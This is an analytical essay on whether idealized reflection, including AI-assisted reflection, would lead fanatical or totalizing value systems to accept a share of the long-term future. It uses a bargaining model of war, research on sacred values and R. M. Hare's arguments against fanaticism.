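# Would idealized reflection lead totalizing value systems to accept a share?

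## What is a totalizing value system, and what does it mean to accept a share?

A totalizing value system is a set of values whose demands cover everything, including what other people do with their own resources. Some religious creeds and political ideologies fit this description, as do a few philosophical theories. Most people have more limited values. They want certain things for themselves and those close to them, and they tolerate a lot of conduct they dislike, even though they have opinions about how strangers should live. Someone with a totalizing system doesn't limit their demands in this way, and may see an offer of part of the world, however large, as the loss of the rest.

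People who study the very long-term future worry about this because there may one day be a great deal to divide. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that humanity will probably be able to settle other star systems. The first settlers would take essentially all the resources anyone will ever reach, and if AI causes industry to expand explosively, settlement could begin within years or decades. Someone would then have to decide how much of the universe to devote to each idea of the good. A division will hold only if the people with the most sweeping demands go along with it or are too weak to upset it. One hope is that they would go along with it after thinking harder and learning more.

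### Exclusivist and maximizing views

On an exclusivist view, other people's ways of life are bad in themselves. For example, followers of a religion might believe that other people's worship is evil wherever it occurs. They would object to a heretical temple on a planet they will never visit, even if they had no use for the planet.

Someone with a maximizing view always wants more resources for their goal, but doesn't necessarily object to what others do with theirs. One example is a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce) who would like every galaxy full of happy lives. If the neighbours use a galaxy for something else, the utilitarian thinks they have missed an opportunity but has no quarrel with how they live. If that galaxy went dark and everyone in it died painlessly, the utilitarian would count this as a loss, provided the lives there had been good,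 whereas a strict exclusivist might count it as an improvement.

Real creeds are not always easy to classify. Forethought lists what various moral outlooks would regard as the great catastrophe of the present day, and for most religious views it is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Such believers may think only that the world lacks much of the value it could have had, not that it is worse than an empty one. A believer who grieves over unsaved souls is rather like the utilitarian for the purpose of dividing the universe, while one who sees false worship itself as an offence is an exclusivist.

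The distinction matters as soon as anyone tries to design an arrangement that suits two views at once. David Althaus and co-authors (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay posted on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, in February 2026, borrow the term "resource-compatible" for views that can share. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a single society whose members have plenty of both. Nothing similar would satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because Nazi ideology requires that there be no Jews. The essay also calls such preferences "fussy", meaning that they rule out the great majority of ways the world could be. (Forethought uses the same word for something else, a view on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A utilitarian can be fussy in that sense and an excellent neighbour.)

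The Mongol conquests are hard to classify. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader offered them as an example of atrocities without much ideology, since the Mongols wanted an empire and did not think their enemies evil. The reply from the essay's side was that such "pure conquerors" would in principle be open to reflection and compromise, and so threaten the long-term future less than fanatics do. According to scholarship cited in the exchange, however, Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had destined him to rule, so anyone who denied his right to world power became an enemy. The reader answered that the early empire tolerated many religions, but a conqueror can evidently be indifferent to how people worship and still insist that everyone obey him alone.

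Some people have wishes about the fate of others that no division of resources would meet. The essay reports a survey of how common such wishes are, covering 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of those who passed gave all three of the following answers: they agreed that if hell did not exist people should create it, chose "forever" as the proper length of extreme punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unending pain. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. The respondents were paid to answer a strange hypothetical online, and about two thirds of them failed the checks. The results still make it hard to dismiss such wishes as fringe, but the survey did not measure how many respondents would fight for them or turn down a bargain.

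### How much is enough

Values differ in how quickly resources satisfy them, whether or not they are totalizing. Someone is linear in resources if they value twice the resources exactly twice as much, however much they already have. This person is indifferent between a hundred galaxies for certain and a coin toss between two hundred and none. Someone whose preferences are quickly satisfied takes the certain hundred, because a second hundred would add almost no value for them.

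Selfish desires tend to be satisfied with limited resources. Althaus and co-authors suppose that most people, thinking only of themselves, would be quite happy with a galaxy or two, and some frugal ones with a solar system. Moral desires often have no such limit. A utilitarian who cares about total happiness has as much reason to fill the last galaxy as the first, and Forethought points out that, on such a view, filling one galaxy with good lives could achieve billions of times as much as never leaving our solar system. Wanting more resources can therefore come from taking every possible life seriously, so it isn't in itself a sign of greed or bad character.

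How much a value system wants is also separate from how intolerant it is. A sect might need only one valley for itself but still insist that nobody anywhere blaspheme, and a second valley would not satisfy that demand. Conversely, a state can be aggressive but want only a finite amount. Althaus and co-authors think the territorial aims of today's China and Russia may be limited to land that each claims on historical grounds, whereas Osama bin Laden wanted a global caliphate. They admit that nobody knows whether either state would stop once it had the land it claims.

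### What makes a fanatic

Ideological fanaticism mostly concerns how people hold a value system rather than the system's content. Althaus and co-authors identify it by three features, which they say reinforce each other.

- Absolute certainty, about facts and about morals. The fanatic has found an infallible authority, whether a scripture, a party or a leader, and treats doubt as wickedness. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan to the same effect about its own organisation.
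- "Manichean tribalism", a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them".
- Readiness to use any means, including mass violence.

People can have each mark to a greater or lesser degree, and the essay treats those who score high on all of them as the most worrying. Its example of someone who does not is a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi". A Bayesian here is a person who holds beliefs with degrees of confidence and adjusts them as evidence comes in. The Bayesian Nazi may want the same monstrous things today as any other Nazi, but he lacks absolute certainty, so an argument or a fact could in principle change his mind. The essay separates fanaticism from strong conviction in much the same way, using the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

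Philosophers have arrived at a similar list. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas finds three features in most accounts since the early modern period: unwavering commitment, rigid certainty, and a willingness to impose costs on oneself and others. Unlike Althaus's list, this one doesn't include a hated enemy. On Katsafanas's account, a person could be a fanatic without demonizing anyone, which seems right for some ascetics and martyrs. He also quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who attributes to the fanatic "the refusal or inability to think critically". The difference between the two matters a great deal, because better information and patient help might cure an inability, but a refusal would have to end before any help could begin.

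In decision theory, "fanaticism" means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine one's choices, which is unrelated to the trait discussed here. The word has also long been used as an insult. Katsafanas notes that nineteenth-century writers applied it to both abolitionists and their opponents.

Estimates of how many fanatics there are deserve little weight. Althaus and co-authors suggest 500 million to 1 billion people, roughly 6–12% of the world, but stress that the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. They mainly use support for ideological violence as a proxy for the other traits. Yet some of the survey answers they use, such as agreement that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society, do not mention violence, and few show how a person would respond to a good argument.

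### Dividing the future

A share-based settlement is an agreement that gives each value system control over part of the future's resources. In a 2018 interview that Althaus and co-authors quote, the philosopher William MacAskill described a simple version that would divide the universe equally among the ten billion or so people alive, giving each perhaps a thousand galaxies. Other versions could divide it by creed or country, or attach conditions to what owners may do.

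Giving each party a share may prevent a war that would leave all sides worse off, because everyone would have something to lose. It also insures against error, because at least some of the universe will go well if one party turns out to have the right view of what matters. The parties can also use their shares for moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards. For example, Althaus suggests in a comment on the essay that someone with a mild preference for leaving nature untouched might let others remove the suffering of wild animals, if they offered enough resources in return and did the work tactfully. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if only a narrow range of futures is any good, partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what was possible.

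Forethought raises the objections that an equal division could give vast resources to people who squander them or use them for harm, and that from some environmentalist and suffering-focused standpoints widespread settlement of space would be a catastrophe under any allocation. Althaus and co-authors add that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so they would like any founding charter to forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Such a charter would limit what can be done with a share, and it shows that acceptance has to be mutual, since fanatics must tolerate their neighbours and also be tolerable to them in what they do within their own share.

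A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Offering compensation can make matters worse, because the holder sees it as a request to betray the value. When two groups hold sacred values over the same object, they may find no division that both can accept. The usual example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, the holiest site in Judaism, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, also stands. Not every sacred value leads to conflict. Someone who holds human rights sacred can still live beside people of nearly any creed, because honouring those rights requires only that nobody kills or tortures.

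### Forms of idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is a process meant to show what someone would value with fuller information, clearer reasoning and more time. Its simplest form is a thought experiment in which one person has all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in logic and can think for as long as they like.

AI advice would turn some of this into an actual procedure. Forethought imagines people with superintelligent advisers running billions of personal reflections, each simulating what they would conclude after millions of years of thought from a different starting point. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would act on what humanity would jointly want after idealized reflection. In the long reflection, an idea associated with the philosopher Toby Ord among others, humanity would do the thinking itself,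 deliberating for a period before making irreversible decisions about its future.

### Three ways to end up at peace

Suppose a follower of the creed that abhors other people's worship goes through one of these processes and then signs a settlement. The signature could mean any of three things.

The follower may be a convert, who has dropped the view after concluding that there was never anything wrong with how the neighbours prayed. Or the follower may be a tolerant believer, who still thinks the worship wrong but has found a reason to leave it alone, perhaps respect for conscience or the thought that forced devotion is worthless. Or the follower may be a reluctant settler, who believes exactly what they believed before but has concluded that a war would not be worth the losses.

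Nobody could tell the convert, the tolerant believer and the reluctant settler apart on the day they signed the peace. Suppose someone later offered each of them total victory with nothing to lose. The convert would not want it and the tolerant believer would turn it down, but the reluctant settler would accept at once. A peace with reluctant settlers therefore lasts only as long as they would lose too much by fighting, and a new weapon or a weakened neighbour could end it.

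Better information alone might lead many people with totalizing values to settle reluctantly for a share. In 2014 the Islamic State had perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion, and it took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its military. Althaus and co-authors use the case to illustrate the overconfidence of fanatics. A leadership that judged its chances soberly might have settled for a smaller territory without giving up any of its religious beliefs.

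One category can also turn into another over time. In the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the US federal government put the Church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, which Forethought calls conveniently timed. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. The Church first gave it up under duress, but later Mormons came to reject it out of conviction, whatever Woodruff himself believed. Researchers who study violent extremists make a related distinction between disengagement (giving up violence) and deradicalization (giving up the beliefs that justified it), and the reluctant settler has at most disengaged.

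Reflection might not lead the follower to accept a share. Psychologists use the term belief polarization for cases in which two people with opposed beliefs move further apart after seeing the same evidence. If longer and better-informed reflection worked like that, the follower could keep the same demands and have a stronger case for refusing any share.

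## What would reflection have to change before such a system took a share?

People who might be able to take everything will accept a share only if they prefer it to fighting for the whole. A small model shows what that preference depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, but many political scientists reason the same way when they treat war as a failed bargain, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided.

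### A model of sharing and fighting

Imagine two groups: believers whose creed abhors other people's worship, and utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible. They can divide all the available resources by agreement, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war has left. If the believers end up with a share s, the outcome is worth this much to them:

s − k(1 − s)

The first s is the good the believers see in their own share. The utilitarians get the rest, 1 − s, and k is how much the believers hate what others do with resources. If k is 0, the believers don't care what the utilitarians do with their share. If k is 1, they consider a galaxy controlled by the utilitarians as bad as a galaxy of their own is good.

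Let p be the believers' chance of winning a war, and c the fraction of resources that the war destroys. Destroyed resources count as zero for everyone. Victory is then worth 1 − c to the believers. Defeat leaves the utilitarians holding 1 − c, which the believers value at −k(1 − c). Weighting the two outcomes by their chances makes the war worth (1 − c)(p − k(1 − p)), so the believers do at least as well by settling whenever

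s ≥ (1 − c)p + ck/(1 + k)

Suppose the believers have a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of everything (p = 0.3, c = 0.2). Without hatred, they will settle for 24% of the resources. At k = 1 they demand 34%, and as k grows their demand approaches 44%. The utilitarians, who have a 70% chance of winning and no hatred, need 56% and so can give up at most 44%. A deal is therefore always possible, but as k grows, the range of splits both sides would accept shrinks from 20% of the resources to almost nothing.

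| The believers' hatred of others' use of resources | Least share they accept if they think p = 0.3 | Least share they accept if they think p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Moderate (k = 1) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Extreme (k very large) | just under 0.44 | just under 0.68 |

Hatred raises the believers' demand only when war is destructive. It makes both defeat and sharing worse for them, and if war destroyed nothing, the two effects would cancel out and they would demand exactly p however much they hated their neighbours. But believers who hate their neighbours would rather see a galaxy destroyed than held by heretics. They therefore see some good in a war that destroys a fifth of the universe, even if they lose it, and demand a larger share in return for not fighting.

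Agreement is much harder if both sides hate each other. If they have the same k, no division satisfies both once k exceeds 1. Each galaxy then gives its owner 1 unit of value but takes more than 1 from the other side, so its combined value to them is negative. At k = 2, for example, the weaker side demands a share of about 0.37 and the stronger about 0.69, which add up to more than the whole.

If the two sides hate each other to different degrees, a deal exists only when the product of their two values of k is 1 or less. So if one side became fully tolerant, a settlement would be possible however much the other side hated it, provided that both judged their chances correctly. But the tolerant side may have to give the haters 44% where it could otherwise have given them 24%, so the haters have a reason to exaggerate their hatred and perhaps to keep it.

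False beliefs can prevent a deal even when nobody hates anybody. Tolerant believers who wrongly think they have a 60% chance of winning demand 0.48, which is more than the utilitarians can give. If they learn the true odds, their demand falls to 0.24 and a deal is possible again. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that religious fanatics often believe God is on their side, while some secular ones have trusted in the laws of history. These people could not accept the true odds without giving up part of their creed.

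More accurate beliefs can also make peace less likely. Tolerant believers who had underrated themselves would raise their demand from 0.24 to 0.40 if they learned that their chance of winning was really 50%. If both sides learned that a war would destroy only 2% of resources, the range of possible deals would shrink to 2% as well. Leaders who expect to be safe during the war may already act as if it would destroy that little. Some people also want the war. The Islamic State wasted resources trying to hold Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle.

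The model also assumes that the believers' satisfaction rises in proportion to their share of resources. If it rose only with the square root of their share, and they had no hatred, they would settle for about 7%. This doesn't show whether reflection would make people easier or harder to satisfy.

Reflection could therefore bring the believers to a settlement by correcting their overconfidence or weakening their intolerance. Neither would be enough for someone who refuses to trade away a sacred value, because the formula assumes that people will give up some of what they care about in return for enough of something else.

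### Refusing to name a price

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the tragic versions, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. In the taboo versions, he had to choose between paying $1 million for a transplant to save one boy and spending the money on equipment and salaries. The versions also differed in what he chose and in whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

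Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.4 when the director kept the money for the hospital. More surprisingly, when the director saved Johnny, deliberation increased outrage, from 1.5 for saving him at once to 3.4 for saving him after much thought. When the choice was between two boys, long thought reduced outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

This is a difficulty for idealized reflection, which consists largely of long thought. If believers agree to spend years weighing the true faith against a number of galaxies, their own community may think they have already done something shameful, whatever they conclude. If they saw the choice as tragic, perhaps as a conflict between stamping out false worship and sparing the lives of the faithful, the same deliberation would look serious. Reflection might therefore have to change how they classify the choice before it could change their answer.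 However, the experiment measured how onlookers judged an imaginary administrator, and people may judge themselves more or less harshly.

What people consider taboo also varies between political groups. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, human organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were outraged. The libertarians hardly minded, but there were only 12 of them.

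Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran similar experiments on people involved in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but the researchers classed them as "moral absolutists" only if they ruled out a compromise however much it would benefit their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and roughly 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

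Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, a third of the settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and that there would be two states. Another third read the same deal, except that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years. The rest read the first deal with a different addition, that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

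The money softened opposition among those who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Some of the experiments added the promise of a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and absolutists reacted badly to that too. In the model, avoiding the damage of war is the only reason to settle. These results suggest that pointing out this benefit to absolutists as part of a bargain could make them less willing to accept the bargain.

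Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When the other side gave up something sacred of its own, the odds of a settler expressing intense support for violence were a quarter of those under the plain deal. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved, as did the odds that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so they don't seem to have valued the concession for its practical effects. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, similarly wanted Israel to apologize for the events of 1948. He said the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

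These experiments measured hostility to a deal, and absolutists who are less angry about a deal may still vote against it. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, but even then the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence was borderline in one analysis. The concessions also may not have been purely symbolic. A Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would be an enormous step, although the deal already specified that Israel would take in no refugees.

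Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, report that the backfire effect has since appeared in Iran (over the nuclear programme), Indonesia (over Sharia law) and India (over Kashmir and the Babri Masjid, a disputed mosque site). Two of the three also ran the original study, so their review is not an outside check. They also report that offers in exchange for giving up the right of return backfired even among Palestinians who did not themselves treat it as sacred. Perhaps people resent an attempt to buy what their community holds sacred, whatever their private view of it.

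Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018), in *Contested Ground*, used survey experiments to separate material from symbolic attachment to the West Bank among Jewish Israelis. They found symbolic attachment among centrist and moderate-right voters as well as on the far right, and concluded that this leaves any Israeli leader much less room to bargain. These findings may not generalize to other countries. *Uneven ground* reports an experiment in which Serbs' attachments to Kosovo, Bosnia and Montenegro varied too much to fit the common scholarly expectation that appeals to national identity win more support for territorial claims than appeals to security or prosperity do.

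Researchers disagree about how firm these refusals are. Ginges and colleagues were partly answering earlier claims that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people compromise when offered enough. Some evidence supports those claims. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied people who thought, for example, that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting old-growth forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on their refusals. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* interprets this result as a sign that some absolute rules come from a failure to imagine exceptions. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

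If a lack of imagination is the problem, reflection should be a good remedy. But a settler who may lose a home is in a very different position from a person who has never considered an exception to a rule about forests. Ginges and colleagues varied what they offered the absolutists but did not ask them to look for exceptions, so their results don't show whether doing so would work in a conflict. Sheikh and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Palestinians and found that those who held an issue sacred were less open to social influence about it. Imperial Japan shows that a sacred refusal can give way, but that this may take extreme pressure. Its government arguably regarded surrender as unthinkable, and it held out through the loss of its fleet, the firebombing of its cities, the destruction of Hiroshima and a Soviet declaration of war before giving in after the second atomic bomb.

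### What trade adds to a share

In the model, whatever one side gains in a division, the other loses. In practice, people with different value systems often want different things, and each side can then do much better than its share would suggest. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good future and a small group is utilitarian. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the world they want, and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for, even though the utilitarians would hold almost all the territory.

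Other differences leave similar room for moral trade. Some people may want rocky planets to live on while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some may care especially about our own solar system, or may want their resources soon, and they can trade with people who don't mind where or when they get theirs. Differences in attitude to risk also help, since even a very advanced civilization may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. (People can also use bargaining for extortion, which is a serious danger.)

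Resource-compatible views, like those of the lovers of bliss and the lovers of wisdom, allow something better than a swap. Suppose each group controls half the universe. If they keep to themselves, each gets half of what it could have had by controlling the whole universe. If they instead fill the whole universe with a joint society that is 80% as good by each group's standards as the one it would have built alone, each gets 80%.

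Forethought argues that people with similar values can find these arrangements harder to reach than people with different values. In its example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie could hold her services in a forest that Claudia wants to preserve. She has much less to offer Bob, because they agree that nobody can worship two gods in a single act. Forethought also expects small gains between people who are linear in resources and give the distant future full weight, if each needs a very particular arrangement of matter to get the most value from it. Two such people can do little more than divide the universe and leave each other alone.

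Close rivals may also hate each other more than they hate strangers. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, and the Islamic State murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. In the model, such pairs have a high k and little to trade, so a settlement between them would depend almost entirely on whether reflection made them more tolerant. Where trades do exist, reflection and AI advice could help people find them. Forethought imagines vast numbers of superintelligent delegates searching for bargains using very few resources.

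### Truces and principled tolerance

Suppose the believers have lost their hatred and settled with the utilitarians for a share of 0.34, halfway between the least they would accept and the most the utilitarians would give. They prefer this share to fighting only while their chance of winning stays below about 43%. If a new weapon raised that chance to 60%, they would need a share of 0.48, so fighting would be better for them than keeping the old bargain. A lack of hatred makes a deal easier to reach, but people who always want more resources still have a motive to take their neighbours' galaxies once they expect to gain by it.

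The two sides could renegotiate as their strength changed, but a side that expects to become weaker may attack first. If the utilitarians expect the believers' chance of winning to rise to 90%, they can hope to keep at most 28% of the universe afterwards, whereas a war today is worth 56% to them. The believers might promise not to exploit their new strength, but the utilitarians would have little reason to trust them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union, which broke out partly because the Finns could not trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was asking for. It adds that fanatics probably have this problem more than most, since people readily believe their threats but doubt their promises.

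In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls called this kind of truce a modus vivendi and contrasted it with agreement on principle. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so if they tolerated each other, it was only because neither could win, and either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant. In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people of different faiths and philosophies each find moral reasons within their own outlook to support the same political rules, and they keep supporting those rules even if their own side comes to dominate.

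The reluctant settler keeps a modus vivendi, which can fail whenever p or c changes. The tolerant believer's restraint doesn't depend on the odds of winning, so it survives a shift in power, even with a very high k. To produce this kind of peace, reflection would have to give believers a reason for restraint that they could accept as believers.

Rawls offered one such reason. The evidence on the deepest questions is complex, people weigh it differently, and their experience of life affects how they judge it, so honest and careful people will go on reaching different conclusions. Someone can accept this, remain sure of their own faith, and still think it unreasonable to impose that faith by force. Fanatics, who treat doubt as wickedness, are among the people least likely to accept this argument. Rawls did not expect everyone to accept it, and he thought a free society would have to restrain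 doctrines that reject its basic liberties. But he also thought that people who first accepted a truce out of necessity could come to value it for its own sake.

Enforcement might hold such a system to a share even if it doesn't accept sharing on principle. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, which would solve the problem of mutual distrust. Such a contract could hold the believers to their 34% even after their chance of winning a war had risen to 90%, so the utilitarians would not need to attack first. But the believers would have to sign it, and an absolutist who regards any division as a betrayal would refuse.

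## Can logic and full information refute a fanatic?

An absolutist who refuses to accept only a share might be making a mistake. If logic and facts can expose the mistake, idealized reflection should correct it. Some fanatics are misinformed, like a Nazi who hates Jews because he thinks they secretly run the world. Others are inconsistent, like an inquisitor who burns Protestants for their beliefs but calls it murder when Protestants burn Catholics for theirs. A coherent fanatic has the facts right, would apply his rule to himself, and still wants the same terrible things.

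Logic and science probably cannot rule out the coherent fanatic. Gibbard (2007) points out in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* that two people could agree on every empirical fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Whoever is wrong need not have misunderstood a concept or broken a rule of logic. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who described fanatics as refusing or unable to think critically, accepted that facts alone settle no moral question, but he thought that facts combined with the logic of the word "ought" could settle a great many.

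### Hare's argument from swapped places

Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptive: someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" wants it done and will try to do it. He also held that they are universal, because they mention no particular people. If I ought to do something to you, you ought to do it to me if we swapped places and everything else stayed the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B can decide to lock A up without contradicting himself. But if B says that he *ought* to lock A up, he accepts a rule under which C should do the same to him, and he is unlikely to want that. B could not avoid this conclusion by paying off his own debt, because the rule would still apply to the imaginary case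 in which he had one.

*Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book (Hare, 1963), presents an argument between a liberal and a committed fascist. Suppose someone gave a Nazi overwhelming evidence that he and his wife were both the children of Jews. Hardly any Nazi would then ask to go to a concentration camp with his family, so hardly any can sincerely believe that all Jews ought to die. But a few might. A Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish sincerely holds a universal judgement. Hare conceded in 1963 that his argument could not refute such a person, but took comfort in the thought that there were not many of them.

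The concession may be larger than Hare thought, because a fanatic who notices an inconsistency can remove it in more than one way. The inquisitor could stop burning Protestants. He could also explain that his rule was always to burn people for *false* beliefs, that Protestants who burn Catholics are misapplying it, and that he would deserve to be burned himself if he fell into heresy. This rule names nobody, and a religion that claims to be true for everyone will usually have one like it. Adherents of a totalizing creed seldom want exceptions for themselves, so consistency is a less serious test for them than for a creditor who does.

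Hare's definition of a fanatic is also problematic. His liberal puts people's interests ahead of his own ideals, while his fanatic lets an ideal override everyone's interests, including his own. Berki (1974), in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, doubts that anyone can separate the two so sharply. A believer who thinks heresy leads to eternal torment would say he is protecting the heretics' most important interest, and the disagreement is then about whether he is right about hell.

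Hare had seen fanaticism first-hand. The Japanese army captured him at Singapore in 1942 and made him work on the railway from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper written a few years after the war, he imagined himself as an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work. He wrote that he could show the commander exactly what each choice would bring about, but after that "I can only leave him to choose".

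### Making the victim's preferences one's own

Hare had become more ambitious by *Moral Thinking* (1981). *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee 1992), a thesis on how the argument developed, identifies the most dramatic change as a new premise that nobody can fully know another person's preferences without coming to have the same preferences. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz 2009) illustrates this premise with a teacher who would like to cycle to a meeting on a fine day. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting and want him to drive. Suppose that the teacher's wish to cycle has a strength of 4, John's wish a strength of 3, and Mary's a strength of 2. (Hare more or less took it for granted that such comparisons are possible, which many economists and philosophers dispute.) The reasoning has four steps.

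1. If the teacher thinks he ought to cycle, he must want the same thing to happen in the imaginary cases where he is John or Mary.
2. To test this, he imagines being each of them completely, with their body, character, beliefs and desires as well as their circumstances.
3. Once he fully knows what he would want as John, he now wants that too, with strength 3, for the case in which he is John. The same goes for Mary, with strength 2.
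4. All three wishes now belong to him, so he weighs them as he would weigh any conflicting wishes of his own. Driving wins by 5 to 4.

Anyone who reasons like this becomes a preference utilitarian, who judges actions by how far they satisfy everybody's preferences. An ideal counts only as one preference among many. The Nazi has to weigh his wish for a world without Jews against the wishes of all the people he would kill, and Hare thought that giving his own wish extra weight because it was an ideal would be a form of egoism. A fanatic's preference could still outweigh everyone else's if it were intense enough. Hare accepted this but thought it very unlikely, since people rarely want an ideal as much as its victims want to live.

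Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not guarantee everyone a share. Suppose a billion believers want a sect of a thousand people to stop praying, and each member of the sect cares about praying ten thousand times as much as each believer cares about stopping it. The believers' preferences still outweigh the sect's by a hundred to one. The economist John Harsanyi avoided results like this by refusing to count malicious preferences, but Hare was inclined to count every preference. The argument protects people from a small band of fanatics far better than it protects a small minority from a large and mildly intolerant majority.

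### Imagining a preference without acquiring it

Most critics attack the third step. The philosopher Richard Chappell does so on his blog, in Philosophy, et cetera's *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008). These two statements sound alike, but one can be true without the other:

- If I were in that situation, I would want X.
- I now want X to happen if I am ever in that situation.

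A Nazi can admit that he would bitterly oppose the Final Solution if he were a Jew, and add that he would then be misguided and nobody should listen to him. Decent people reason in the same way. Chappell can imagine having racist preferences, and he wants that imaginary version of himself to have more contact with different kinds of people, in the hope that he would change. Rabinowicz makes the same point with a sadist. Knowing that I would enjoy hurting people if I were a sadist doesn't make me want that sadist to get his way.

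Hare knew the difference between the two statements. He argued that anyone who fully appreciates the first will come to accept the second, and that a person who doesn't has failed to imagine the situation properly. He added that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so thinking of the person on the receiving end as *me* already means taking that person's side to some extent.

The answer is plausible for pain, because if I picture myself on fire and feel no aversion, I have probably not grasped what being on fire is like. It is much less plausible for convictions. A believer who vividly imagines burning as a heretic might well come to dislike burning heretics, but he could imagine every detail of a heretic's devotion without wanting the heretic's temple to stand. So vivid imagination might make an exclusivist gentler, perhaps content to close temples and re-educate the young, but leave him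 just as opposed to sharing the world. Hare's claim about "I" doesn't help much either. If "I might have been a heretic" describes a real possibility, it is hard to see how the meaning of "I" could settle what anyone must want to happen in it.

Peter Singer, a former student of Hare's, defended him by arguing that on Hare's view no preference is objectively better than any other, so the Nazi can't dismiss his imagined Jewish self's preferences as mistaken. Chappell replies that the Nazi doesn't need to, because if preferences require no justification, he can prefer that certain other preferences go unsatisfied, even when they are his own. A commenter on the post suggested that a properly universal rule is one that everybody affected could endorse, which the Nazi's is not. But on Hare's assumptions that requirement comes close to saying that everyone's preferences must count, and the Nazi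 has been given no reason to accept it.

The fourth step also has a gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The teacher wants to cycle in the actual situation and to drive in two imaginary ones, where he is John or Mary. These wishes don't conflict, because cycling today doesn't frustrate what he wants for the case in which he is Mary. Hare tried to create a conflict by having the teacher extend his wish to cycle to each imaginary case in turn. This works with two people, because the stronger preference prevails. With three, the wish to cycle outweighs John's 3 and then Mary's 2, although the two together would outweigh it. By this method, a believer's wish to ban a rival faith, at strength 4, would prevail over the wishes of a million worshippers at strength 3, because it would be compared with each of theirs separately.

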